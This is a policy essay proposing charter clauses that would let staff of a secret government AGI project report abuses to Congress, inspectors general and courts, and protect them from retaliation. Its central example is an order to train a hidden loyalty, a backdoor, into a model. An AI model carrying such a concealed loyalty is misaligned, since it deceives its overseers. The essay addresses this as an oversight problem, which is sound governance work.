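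An internal panel is the wrong place to accuse the director, who may have chosen its members. The panel should be required to forward any allegation of a prohibited act to someone outside the project within a day.

### Dissent on the Manhattan Project

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs had only internal routes for raising concerns. James Franck, a Nobel laureate, joined the project's Chicago laboratory on condition that he could put his views to a senior policymaker before the United States used a bomb. In June 1945 he and six colleagues wrote a report urging the government to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited ground first. Franck took it to Washington for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, but had to leave it with Stimson's staff. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago work, attached a note saying that the report overlooked the lives a quick end to the war would save.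 Days later Compton and three other scientific advisers told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

In July another Chicago physicist, Leo Szilard, collected 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman against using the bomb unless Japan had refused published surrender terms. Szilard followed the secrecy rules and gave the petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to an army colonel on 24 July, and the colonel sent it to General Leslie Groves, who commanded the whole project. Groves kept it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office. The United States bombed Hiroshima five days later, and Truman apparently never saw the petition.

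Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, asked to leave in late 1944 after concluding that Germany would not build a bomb. Security officers confronted him with a file of allegations that he planned to spy for the Soviet Union. He rebutted them, and his superiors let him go on condition that he not tell his colleagues why. He did not publish a full account until 1985, so he warned nobody when he resigned.

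Better channels might not have changed the decision. Truman's advisers had already discussed a demonstration and rejected it. But everyone who handled Szilard's petition worked for the project it criticised, and Groves could defeat it by holding it for a week. Szilard could not have gone to Congress either, since officials had told only a few of its leaders about the bomb.

### The 21-day route to Congress

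Today the main legal way to report a problem outside a secret American programme is to raise an "urgent concern". Section 3033 of Title 50, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§3033 Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, defines this as a serious or flagrant abuse, breach of law or deficiency in "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity". It must concern national security, not a difference of opinion about policy, so Franck and Szilard would not have qualified. Lying to Congress about an intelligence activity and reprisals for an earlier report also count.

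An engineer in the intelligence community would take these steps:

1. She gives her complaint to the inspector general in writing. If she cannot write it down, the inspector general must make a record of what she says.
2. She confirms that she intends to report the matter to Congress. The inspector general then has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. The inspector general sends the complaint and the decision to the director of national intelligence (DNI), who has 7 calendar days to forward them to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
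4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or does not pass it on accurately, she may contact the committees herself. Before she does, she must send the DNI notice through the inspector general, then obtain and follow the DNI's directions on how to make contact securely.

The two deadlines add up to 21 days. The first used to run from the day the inspector general received the complaint. *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes that older rule. Since Congress amended the law in December 2024, the first deadline has run from the day the employee confirms that she intends to report to Congress, so she should confirm this in writing when she files her complaint.

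This route may not cover an AGI project, because training a hidden loyalty into a general-purpose model at the Department of Energy is not obviously an "intelligence activity", even if the model later goes to the NSA. The charter should state that the project's work counts as an intelligence activity for this purpose, or include its own definition. Cross-referencing an existing definition could cause problems, because a parallel rule for other agencies, in PolicyRisk's *§416 Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, still has older wording that requires the activity to involve classified information.

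The fourth step is the weakest. The law sets no deadline for the DNI's directions, and the DNI may be the person she is accusing. Section 416 has a conflict-of-interest rule for agency heads, but they decide for themselves whether they have a conflict, and section 3033 has no such rule for the DNI. She can't ask a court to intervene, because the law rules out judicial review of what the DNI and the inspector general do with her complaint. The DNI can also halt an inspector general's investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the committees within seven days.

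Intelligence whistleblowers must go through the inspector general and alert their agency before contacting Congress, a requirement that Project On Government Oversight's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* calls an "unnecessary hurdle". Congress accepted this requirement in 1998 as a compromise. The Clinton administration's Justice Department argued that the Constitution lets the President decide who may see classified information, even in Congress. Any charter that gives staff a direct route to Congress will meet the same argument.

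### How officials held up two complaints

In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had used a phone call to press Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election opponent. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint urgent and credible and sent it to the acting DNI on 26 August. The acting DNI did not forward it within the seven days because his office had asked the Justice Department whether he had to.

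The Justice Department said no in *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), on the grounds that the President's conduct on the call did not relate to an intelligence activity under the DNI's authority. Congress learned of the complaint only because Atkinson told the committees on 9 September that it existed. The administration gave them the text on 25 September, after press reports and the start of an impeachment inquiry.

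People still dispute how Atkinson handled the case. ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) accuses him of relying on second-hand information and biased witnesses. But he only had to decide whether the complaint appeared credible, and he had 14 days to do it. The White House's own record of the call later supported the complaint's central claim.

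Congress responded in 2022 by giving inspectors general sole authority to decide whether a disclosure is an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*. It also removed the reference to the DNI's authority from section 3033. On paper, the Justice Department can no longer overrule an inspector general on whether a disclosure qualifies. But the phrase "intelligence activity" remains, so even an honest inspector general might still reject the AGI engineer's disclosure.

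The next major test concerned Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI. On 21 May 2025 an intelligence employee alleged that officials had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true. By 9 June she had concluded that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. The employee chose to go to Congress anyway, which required directions from Gabbard's office.

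They took almost eight months to arrive. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reported that the inspector general's office asked for them "at least monthly". The reasons given for the delay included the complexity of the classification, a 43-day government shutdown and a change of general counsel. The new general counsel could not view the complaint until 1 December because he lacked the necessary clearance, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026). On 4 December he said that the White House first had to check whether to claim executive privilege, the President's power to keep some communications from Congress. Gabbard gave her approval on 30 January 2026. A few congressional leaders and their staff began reading the complaint on 2 February,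 257 days after the employee filed it.

Gabbard said that nobody had told her before December that she needed to act. Martina reported in *Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress* that she also argued the 21-day limit applies only to complaints that an inspector general finds both urgent and credible. The statute is less clear. It requires the inspector general to decide "whether" a complaint appears credible and then to send the DNI the decision and the complaint. That could mean sending the complaint even if it doesn't appear credible. A charter should say explicitly that every complaint goes to Congress, with the inspector general's opinion attached.

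The complaint may have been weak. Christopher Fox, who succeeded Johnson, wrote that he would probably not have called it urgent. The Republican chairs of both intelligence committees rejected it (Klepper, 2026, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*). But a strong complaint would have had to wait for the same directions from the same office. When the employee's lawyer offered to brief lawmakers in February, Gabbard's general counsel warned him that he and his client could face criminal charges if they improperly revealed classified material (Associated Press, 2026, *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress*).

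One small provision did help in this case. It lets a complainant tell any member of the intelligence committees, or their staff, that she has filed a complaint and on what date. In November, the lawyer sent the committees a letter about the delay. An engineer on an AGI project should send notice of the filing on the first day, so that somebody in Congress knows when 21 days have passed.

### When Congress may not hear the details

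Even a prompt complaint may reach very few people. Fox wrote that intelligence this sensitive would normally go only to the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees), and only in an oral briefing. The eight read the Gabbard complaint and handed it back. Senator Mark Warner, one of the eight, said the redactions made the allegations hard to evaluate. Three weeks later, the committees still had no access to the intelligence report behind the complaint, according to his office's *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026).

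An AGI project would probably be at least as secret. The government could run it as a special access programme, which is a classified programme closed to anyone not on a named list, whatever their clearance. The Pentagon must normally report such programmes to the congressional defence committees. For the most sensitive ones, the secretary of defense can waive the full report and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. This is also a group of eight, but with different members. An engineer who took a complaint about a Pentagon programme to the intelligence committees might find that most members had never heard of it.

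Members of Congress need no security clearance, but their staff do, and for a special access programme the executive branch must also add staff to the access list. Staff access matters more for AI than for most secrets. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a briefing on the NSA surveillance programme that Justice Department officials would challenge the following year. He wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without his staff. All he could do was keep a copy of the letter in a safe. A senator who hears that a training log contains 4,000 undocumented examples would also be unable to evaluate the information without staff.

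The charter should therefore name the congressional offices that have access to the project from its first day, and put at least two technical staff from each office on the access list. If the executive branch can wait until a complaint arrives to decide who has access, the official under suspicion may make that decision.

Inspectors general have a stronger legal right of access. Under Section 3033, classification or compartmentation alone is not enough reason to deny them material. But Inspector General Fox did not see the Gabbard complaint until late October, the month the Senate confirmed him, and then could not discuss it with the DNI's lawyer for another month. An AGI project should grant its inspector general, a deputy and their lawyers the necessary clearances before it trains its first model.

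### The precedent for reporting on UFOs

Congress has already created a channel for reporting on programmes that it was not sure existed. Some members suspected that the Pentagon or its contractors were hiding recovered craft, and that secrecy agreements kept witnesses quiet. In December 2022 Congress used the annual defence act to create a secure system for reports on "unidentified anomalous phenomena", the government's term for UFOs. The system covers sightings and any related government or contractor programme, including work to recover material or copy it.

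Three features of the act would suit an AGI project. First, it defines the channel by subject, so the channel applies whichever agency or company runs the programme. Second, a report made through the channel does not breach a secrecy agreement and counts as complying with the rules on classified and nuclear information. The nuclear clause would help at the Department of Energy, which has its own secrecy law. Third, if a report concerns a restricted programme that officials have not clearly disclosed to Congress, the Pentagon must tell the relevant committees and congressional leaders within 72 hours.

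In 2024 Congress gave similar protection to disclosures of classified information to intelligence inspectors general. Even someone not cleared for the information commits no violation by disclosing it this way if she follows the security procedures, so an engineer who comes across a file she should not have seen can take it to the inspector general.

The UFO channel sends reports to an office inside the Pentagon, which might be running the programme in question, and an AGI channel should avoid this. The best-known complainant, David Grusch, a veteran of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, took his allegations to the intelligence community's inspector general, who deemed the complaint credible and urgent, according to The Debrief. Congressional hearings followed. In March 2024 the Pentagon office reported that it had found no evidence of hidden craft. It may well be right, but a sceptic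 can object that the Pentagon was investigating itself. A hidden loyalty is much more plausible than a hidden spacecraft, and an AGI channel with the same design would leave the same doubt about whether one existed.

### Inspectors general whom the President can dismiss

All these routes depend heavily on inspectors general. In his first week back in office, in January 2025, President Trump dismissed 15 of the 25 Senate-confirmed inspectors general then serving, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*. The Department of Energy's inspector general was among those dismissed. Federal law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither.

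In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called the dismissals of inspectors general an "obvious" violation of the law, but she did not reinstate anyone. If she had, Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. The law gives inspectors general little protection, because a president only has to wait and explain the dismissal, and the reason does not have to be a good one.

Administrations of both parties had usually left inspectors general in place, except that Ronald Reagan dismissed all of them in 1981 and reappointed five after protests from both parties. A spokesperson for the White House budget office has defended the current administration by calling inspectors general corrupt and partisan, but offered no evidence, according to the Center, a left-leaning think tank. The Center reports that 28 of the posts that need Senate confirmation were vacant in October 2025, with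 nominees for only six. It also found that few inspectors general had published investigations of alleged misconduct in the administration's first nine months. This does not prove that they were afraid, because investigations are slow, but an acting official who saw her predecessor removed has reason to be cautious.

The President can also appoint people he trusts. Fox had worked for Gabbard before the Senate confirmed him in a 51–47 party-line vote. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Tulsi Gabbard’s hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers* accuses Gabbard of placing someone in the inspector general's office to report to her. It also says that front-page stories forced the complaint's release, although Gabbard had approved the release three days before the first story appeared.

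An inspector general is still worth including, because only an inspector with staff on site can quickly secure a training log, and because an inspector can inform Congress against the wishes of the executive branch, as Atkinson did in 2019. Trump dismissed him the following April, but Congress had already acted on the complaint. A charter can use the 30-day notice period to protect later complaints by requiring that every open one go to Congress as soon as the President announces that he is removing the project's inspector.

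### Other people who could receive a report

A project could have its own inspector general, with staff who understand machine learning. A rule could allow the President to dismiss the inspector only for misconduct or neglect, though courts might strike it down. The Supreme Court accepted such a limit for a special prosecutor in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), but its recent decisions on independent agencies favour the President's power to dismiss. The charter should therefore still work if the President can dismiss the inspector at will.

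Nobody in the executive branch can dismiss the staff of a congressional committee. Staff assigned permanently to the project would learn what an ordinary training run looks like, which a senator won't learn from occasional briefings. Their weakness is party loyalty. The committee chairs, who belonged to the President's party, defended Gabbard, while the senior Democrats pursued the matter without the power to issue subpoenas. Reports should go to both parties at the same time, and each party should choose some of the cleared staff.

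The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove him or her. Forethought wants to expand the GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security. The GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not if the records relate to an activity the President has designated as foreign intelligence. The Center reports that the White House budget office has told agencies not to "feel compelled to cooperate" with the GAO. The GAO's audits often take many months, so it is better suited to regular checks of the project's logs than to urgent complaints. O'Keefe and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the GAO and inspectors general are well equipped to oversee the government's use of AI.

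A court can order an official to hand something over, but it cannot search for evidence itself. It would be most useful where the Gabbard complaint stalled, which was over security directions. If officials have not provided these within a few days, a judge with a security clearance could write them.

| Recipient | Who can remove the recipient | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency inspector general | The President, after 30 days' notice | Securing evidence on site | May fear dismissal |
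| Project inspector with job protection | The President, for cause, if courts accept the limit | The same, with AI expertise | Courts may strike down the protection |
| Cleared committee staff | The members who appointed them | Alerting people who control the project's money | Party loyalty |
| GAO | Congress | Regular audits of logs | Slow; cannot sue for intelligence records |
| Federal court | Congress, by impeachment | Ending delays | Cannot investigate |

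British intelligence staff can take some concerns to a senior judge, but they have no statutory right to go to Parliament's intelligence committee. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for them to disclose anything about their work without authority, and in *R v Shayler* (2002) the country's highest court refused to allow a public-interest defence. They may take a concern to a counsellor outside their management line. They can also give information to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a judge whose remit is mainly surveillance, and this breaches no duty of secrecy if it concerns his work. During his term the government generally cannot dismiss him without a vote of both Houses of Parliament, which is much stronger protection than an American inspector general has. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended a new commissioner to investigate staff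 complaints, but Parliament left the 1989 act in place when it passed a new national security law in 2023.

### Whether more channels mean more leaks

Everyone who receives a disclosure is another person whom a foreign service can bribe, hack or trick. Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI labs. If a careless committee aide let a rival steal the project's model, the theft would do more harm than most of the abuses the channel could expose.

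The added risk depends on what the recipients of reports are given. Suppose that 500 people work on the project and the charter adds 20 recipients, an increase of 4 per cent. The recipients do not need the model or the methods for building it. To report a hidden loyalty, an engineer only has to describe an order, some training examples and a gap in a log. She can write her report in a secure room at the project, and the recipients can read it there. But people who receive the project's worst secrets are attractive targets, so the recipients should accept the same vetting and monitoring as the staff.

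Spies such as Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who worked at Los Alamos with full access, passed the Manhattan Project's secrets to Moscow. Franck and Szilard wanted to influence policy and kept to official routes, even when those routes failed them. Hall is harder to classify, because he later said that he had acted out of fear of an American monopoly on the bomb. An official channel might not have satisfied him, and channels should not be designed to satisfy people who want to arm a rival.

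Staff reports can also improve security. Harris and Harris published warnings from lab employees that their companies guarded valuable models poorly and that executives had shut down calls for better protection. One researcher repeated a joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on all of it. If staff can report security holes only to their managers, the people overseeing the project will learn about fewer of them.

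Someone who finds every lawful route blocked may also turn to a journalist, who has no secure room for handling classified information. Nobody knows how often this happens, and some people will leak regardless of which channels exist. Still, a government that wants to keep an AGI project secret has reason to let a complaint reach 20 vetted people within a week rather than leave it in a safe for eight months, during which its author may lose patience and leak it.

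### A draft clause

The project's charter could set up the external channel like this.

> Anyone with access to the project may report a prohibited act, a breach of law or a serious danger. Reports may go to the project's inspector, the reviewing court, or the chair or senior minority member of a committee named in this charter (the "named members"). A report made in a secure room or through an approved system does not breach any secrecy agreement, classification rule or access restriction. Each named member, and two technical staff chosen by that member, must have access to the project's work from its first day. The inspector must send every report to the named members of both parties within seven days, with an opinion on whether it is credible. Nobody accused in a report may delay or edit it. If anyone obstructs a report, the person who made it may ask the court to set the terms of delivery,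 and the court must do so within three days. If the President gives notice of removing the inspector, or removes the inspector without notice, all open reports go to the named members that day.

Under this clause, the engineer ordered to plant a hidden loyalty does not have to show that the order concerns an "intelligence activity". She can go straight to a senator who already knows about the project and whose staff can read a training log. If the inspector doubts her, Congress still gets the report, with those doubts attached. A judge has three days to resolve any claim by the director's lawyers that the classification is complex.

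Seven days may still be too long if a model is about to leave the facility, so the emergency message and the power to halt a training run have to cover that case. The fourth paragraph will also bring Congress some trivial reports. The inspector's opinion helps members sort them, and the policy disputes that make up much of ordinary dissent should go to the internal panel first. But a staff member with a dissent like Franck's or Szilard's should be able to ask the panel to forward it, signed, to the named members, even if it alleges no wrongdoing. No general should be able to withhold it from Congress, though Congress can decline to act on it.

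The executive branch would probably attack the second and third paragraphs as an intrusion on the President's control of secrets. Congress has a strong reply, because it can refuse to fund the project until its members and staff have access. It should set this condition before the project starts, since a president who already has a working AGI may need less from Congress.

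## Protecting staff from retaliation

The engineer has refused to plant a hidden loyalty in the model and has reported the order. Her director knows, or can guess, that she reported it. The table lists what he could do to her, most likely first. Nobody has data on retaliation in AI projects, so the ranking is a judgement based on how easy each step is to take and to deny.

| What happens to her | Main remedy today | Main gap |
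|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Complaint to the Office of Special Counsel | Small exclusions are hard to prove |
| Reassignment | The same, with a possible 45-day stay | The President appoints the officials who grant it |
| Loss of clearance | Appeal inside the agency, then a panel of inspectors general | No outside body can restore it |
| Dismissal | Reinstatement and back pay | Long delays |
| Loss of company equity | Claim for damages | Courts may find unvested shares too speculative |
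| Prosecution | Defence at trial | Good motives are no defence |

Retaliation by isolation leaves little paperwork. For example, a director might stop inviting a whistleblower to meetings and remove her from a code repository. In a civilian department she can complain about any "significant change in duties, responsibilities, or working conditions", but she has to show that a series of small exclusions amounts to a significant change. Access logs help because they record the day she lost each permission.

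A reassignment is easier to prove. The Office of Special Counsel can ask any one member of the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) to suspend the reassignment for 45 days, and the member must normally agree. Speed matters because, if a project trains a new model every few months, an employee's old job will no longer exist by the time she wins a ruling two years later.

An official can retaliate against a contractor's employee through her employer. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) investigated a complaint that a government employee told a logistics company to take a worker off a contract. The worker had made protected disclosures during a Navy investigation of the same government employee.

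Dismissal is more visible, and the remedy is slow. The Justice Department fired its pardon attorney, Liz Oyer, in March 2025 after she refused to recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's right to own a gun. Eighteen months later she sued for reinstatement, arguing that the department had broken its own policies (Wagner, 2026, *Former pardon atty calls MSPB ‘a dead end,’ sues for reinstatement*).

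### Who has to prove what

A civil servant who claims retaliation first has to show that her refusal or report was a "contributing factor" in what the agency did to her, though not necessarily the main one. She can do this by showing that the official knew of her report and acted so soon afterwards that a reasonable person could connect the two.

The agency must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing if the engineer had stayed silent. Lawyers often think of this standard as about 75 per cent certainty, although courts attach no number to it. If a judge is 60 per cent sure that the director would have moved her anyway, she wins, even though the agency would have won under the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not.

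In retaliation cases, judges look at how strong the agency's stated reasons are, whether the officials involved had a motive to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who had reported nothing. On an AGI project, only three people might do the whistleblower's job, so there may be nobody to compare her with.

The same rules apply to contractors' employees under section 4712. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), a case about a bank employee, the Supreme Court confirmed that a whistleblower who relies on the contributing-factor test need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. This helps the engineer because a careful director is unlikely to record why he moved her.

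Gitau and colleagues would go further and have the law presume retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, as California already does. The employer could still rebut the presumption. A director could avoid it by waiting until day 91, so a charter should set a longer period.

### Loss of clearance

The proof rules protect the engineer's job but not her security clearance. Revoking her clearance has the same effect as dismissing her, and she has far less chance of getting a revocation reversed than a dismissal.

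This gap comes from *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy refused Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, a clearance because of past convictions and a drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the MSPB could not review the reasons for refusing the clearance. The Board can check that the job needed a clearance and that the agency followed its procedures, but little else. In *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000), the Federal Circuit applied the same rule to an employee who said his agency had suspended his clearance because he was a whistleblower.

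In 2014 Congress enacted section 3341(j) of Title 50, which forbids agencies to revoke a clearance or access in reprisal for a disclosure to a listed recipient. The section has no clause on refusal, so an engineer who refuses an order should also report the order to a listed recipient the same day, because the report may protect her clearance.

A staff member who loses her clearance appeals under section 3341(j) to the agency that took it. Congress first wrote the section to let the agency win on the ordinary standard of proof, with "the utmost deference" to its own assessment of the threat. Intelligence bills have since sought to require clear and convincing evidence, so a drafter should check the wording in force before copying it.

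If the agency rejects her appeal, she can ask the inspector general of the intelligence community for the same kind of external panel that reviews job reprisals. The inspector general does not have to convene one, and the panel's three members can only make recommendations to the agency head.

Challenging a suspended clearance can take longer than the project's most important work. An agency can suspend an employee's clearance for up to a year while it investigates, before the employee has a right to appeal. A panel then has 270 days, and the agency head has another 90. The total is 725 days, not counting the agency's own appeal process.

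She may have no salary for much of this time, because agencies can suspend staff without pay while their clearance is in doubt. In early 2022 the FBI suspended the clearance of Marcus Allen, an employee in its Charlotte office, and then stopped his pay. He had sent colleagues material that questioned official accounts of the January 6 attack, and said the bureau was punishing him for it. In 2024 the FBI restored his clearance and gave him more than two years of back pay.

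In February 2026 the inspector general's staff moved the panel programme to their legal office, expecting this to speed up its decisions, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026). The same report describes "substantive delays" in getting information from other agencies. Investigators often have to request records from units close to, or even led by, the people under investigation. The engineer could face this problem if her director's office keeps the files that explain why she lost her access.

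The strongest reason for leaving clearances to the executive branch is that agencies need to act quickly against real spies, and a judge is poorly placed to assess a counterintelligence warning. But a reviewer can decide whether someone retaliated against an engineer without deciding whether she is trustworthy, and can award pay and damages without restoring her access.

### Disclosures outside the permitted channels

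An engineer who wilfully gives national defence information to a journalist "not entitled to receive it" faces up to ten years in prison for each offence under section 793 of Title 18, part of the Espionage Act of 1917. The Act makes no exception for disclosures in the public interest, and courts have not let defendants argue that they meant well. In 2018 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, received a sentence of five years and three months for sending a news website one classified report on Russian hacking.

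The Act also covers people who keep such documents without authority. An engineer who takes home a copy of the training log to protect herself may commit a crime, even if she shows it to nobody. She may also commit a crime by giving the copy to her own lawyer, if the lawyer has no clearance. She should instead ask the inspector to secure the log on site and write down where it is stored.

Reporting concerns through official channels does not always protect staff from retaliation, as a group of NSA employees learned. William Binney, a senior NSA mathematician, helped design ThinThread, a surveillance system that included privacy protections for Americans. The agency chose a far more expensive programme, Trailblazer, instead. Binney retired in October 2001, as the NSA began the surveillance that Justice Department officials would challenge in 2004. He and his colleagues took their concerns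 to Diane Roark, who oversaw the NSA for the House intelligence committee, and she raised them with her superiors and with officials.

In September 2002 Roark, Binney and two other former NSA employees complained to the Pentagon's inspector general, mainly about waste on Trailblazer. Thomas Drake, still a senior NSA executive, helped the investigators as a witness. The inspector general's classified report of December 2004 supported much of the criticism, and the NSA later abandoned Trailblazer.

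After the *New York Times* revealed that surveillance, FBI agents looking for the newspaper's sources searched the homes of Binney, Roark and the other two complainants in July 2007, and Drake's in November. Prosecutors never charged the four, but in 2010 they charged Drake with ten felonies, five under the Espionage Act for keeping documents, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. The case collapsed days before trial in June 2011. Drake pleaded guilty to misdemeanour computer misuse and received a year's probation. By then he had lost his career and was working in an Apple store.

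From 2006 Drake also went outside the official channels and gave information to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter, though he said none of it was classified. His case therefore does not prove that the government prosecuted him for helping the inspector general. But the other four also had their homes searched, and the complaint had put all their names in one file. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had helped to expose Drake and had destroyed records his lawyers could have used.

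A charter should forbid the inspector's office from telling investigators who has filed a complaint unless a judge approves. The FBI could still investigate a real leak, but the rule would keep a list of people who complained lawfully from becoming a list of suspects.

### Public letters of dissent

On 30 June 2025, several hundred staff of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released a "declaration of dissent" accusing the agency's leaders of ignoring science to benefit polluters. Within days, the EPA put about 140 signatories on paid leave while it investigated them. It said it had a "zero-tolerance policy" for staff who undermined the administration's agenda. It later dismissed several signatories and suspended others without pay.

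The employees had weaker legal protection than many of them probably assumed. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects employees who disclose evidence of wrongdoing or danger, but generally not those who disagree with a lawful policy. Parts of the letter alleged specific harm and other parts were about policy. The employees can also rely on the First Amendment, but courts balance a public employee's right to speak against the agency's need to function.

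The staff of a secret AGI project could not lawfully publish a letter about classified work. The EPA case still matters to them because it shows how quickly an agency can remove 140 people from their work without dismissing anyone. A charter should let groups as well as individuals use its route for signed dissent, and should protect everyone who signs.

### The bodies that enforce the rules

The engineer's rights depend on officials whom the President can now replace much more easily. President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025. Jamieson Greer, who was also the US trade representative, became acting head of the Office of Special Counsel on 21 March, according to the office's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The office then had no permanent head until August 2026, when the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm a group of nominees that included Charles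 Baldis, who had been Greer's senior counsel (FedManager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies* (2026)).

The office was also overloaded. Baldis (2026) told the Senate in his *Prepared Statement* that it received a record 9,820 cases in fiscal year 2025, more than double the average of the previous five years, and resolved 9,536. It obtained nearly 400 favourable outcomes in cases about prohibited personnel practices, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Delivers Exceptional Performance in Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). These figures do not give a success rate, because the case totals include other kinds of complaint, such as those about political activity at work.

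The MSPB has had more serious trouble. It normally has three members and needs two to decide appeals. It lacked a quorum from 2017 to 2022, and again for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed a member, Cathy Harris. The Senate restored the quorum in October 2025 by confirming a second member, but the third seat is still vacant.

The Board has only two members, so when one is recused from an employee's appeal, it cannot rule and the decision of the Board's own judge stands. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) found that this had happened in about 40 per cent of such appeals since October. Henry Kerner, a former Special Counsel, made more than 100 of the recusals, nearly all in whistleblower retaliation cases. The Board replied that many recusals came from the backlog and that the rate would fall. Even so, the Board has been least able to decide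 cases like the engineer's.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. The Court did not rule on the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies in the same way. It adds that the ruling may affect the judges who hear cases inside agencies and job protection across the civil service. *At-Will Agencies, Vulnerable Insiders*, written by whistleblower lawyers for the National Law Review, warns that a president could replace MSPB members with loyalists.

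Staff have the same rights on paper as before, but they should assume that the President can dismiss anyone in the executive branch who rules on their case. Civil servants can appeal the Board's decisions to the Federal Circuit, whose judges have life tenure, though the Board has recently won more than 90 per cent of cases there. Contractors' staff outside intelligence work may have a better forum for retaliation claims, because section 4712 lets them go to a federal trial court if the agency gives them no relief within 210 days.

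### What the figures show

The best large survey of federal workers on this subject dates from 2010, when the MSPB surveyed about 42,000 of them. Roughly 11 per cent said they had seen wrongdoing in the past year, down from about 18 per cent in 1992. About a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats. Respondents also said they cared more about whether the agency would act on a report than about whether they would be punished. If that holds on an AGI project, fast investigations would encourage more reports than stronger remedies for retaliation would.

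Investigators uphold far fewer claims than the survey might suggest. The Daily Beast reported in 2018 on an unfinished review by the intelligence community's inspector general of 190 retaliation cases at six agencies. The agencies had ruled for the employee in one case, which took 742 days. Officials halted the review before it was published.

Defence figures are harder to interpret. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) counts 16 completed investigations between April and September 2025, but these cover misconduct by senior officials and restrictions on service members' contact with Congress or inspectors, as well as reprisal. The total therefore does not show how often complaints are upheld.

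The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Coast Guard, upheld 11 of the 73 retaliation cases (15 per cent) that the office opened and closed in fiscal years 2018 to 2025, according to GAO's *Whistleblower Protection*. More than half of the 73 cases took over three years. In each case the office upheld, the law gave the department's secretary 30 days to decide on a remedy, and the secretary missed that deadline in all 11. By May 2026, six of the 11 employees still had no decision.

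A low rate can have causes other than agencies suppressing good complaints. Some employees report a problem because they expect to be dismissed for poor work. Others mistake an ordinary reorganisation for retaliation. Agencies also settle some strong cases before anyone makes a finding. Offices also calculate the rate differently, with some counting every complaint and others only those they chose to investigate.

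But investigators who always deferred to managers would produce the same low rate. The only way to tell whether this is happening is for outsiders to re-examine a random sample of rejected cases. If they agreed with nearly all the rejections, the rate would be reassuring. The intelligence review might have come close to doing this if officials had let it finish.

### Protecting pay, equity and legal help

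Retaliation works mainly because the employee suffers at once and any remedy comes later. A charter can freeze her position when she refuses or reports, so that protection comes before the harm.

> For one year after a person makes a refusal or report, the project may not dismiss, demote, reassign or discipline them without the reviewing court's consent. The project may suspend their access immediately for security reasons, but it must give the court its evidence within three days. Their pay, benefits and vesting of company shares continue until the court's final ruling. The court must decide whether the refusal or report contributed to the loss of access. If it did, the project must restore access or provide an equivalent job and full compensation, unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. No company may cancel, delay or reduce a person's equity,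 or exclude them from a share sale, because of a refusal or report. Anyone who claims retaliation may choose a lawyer from the project's independent panel of cleared lawyers, at the project's expense.

If a spy who fears exposure files a report to protect himself, the second clause still lets the project shut him out within minutes. He keeps his salary for a while, but that costs very little compared with a stolen model. A poor performer could also file a report to gain a year's protection, but the court can consent to his dismissal if the project has a good case.

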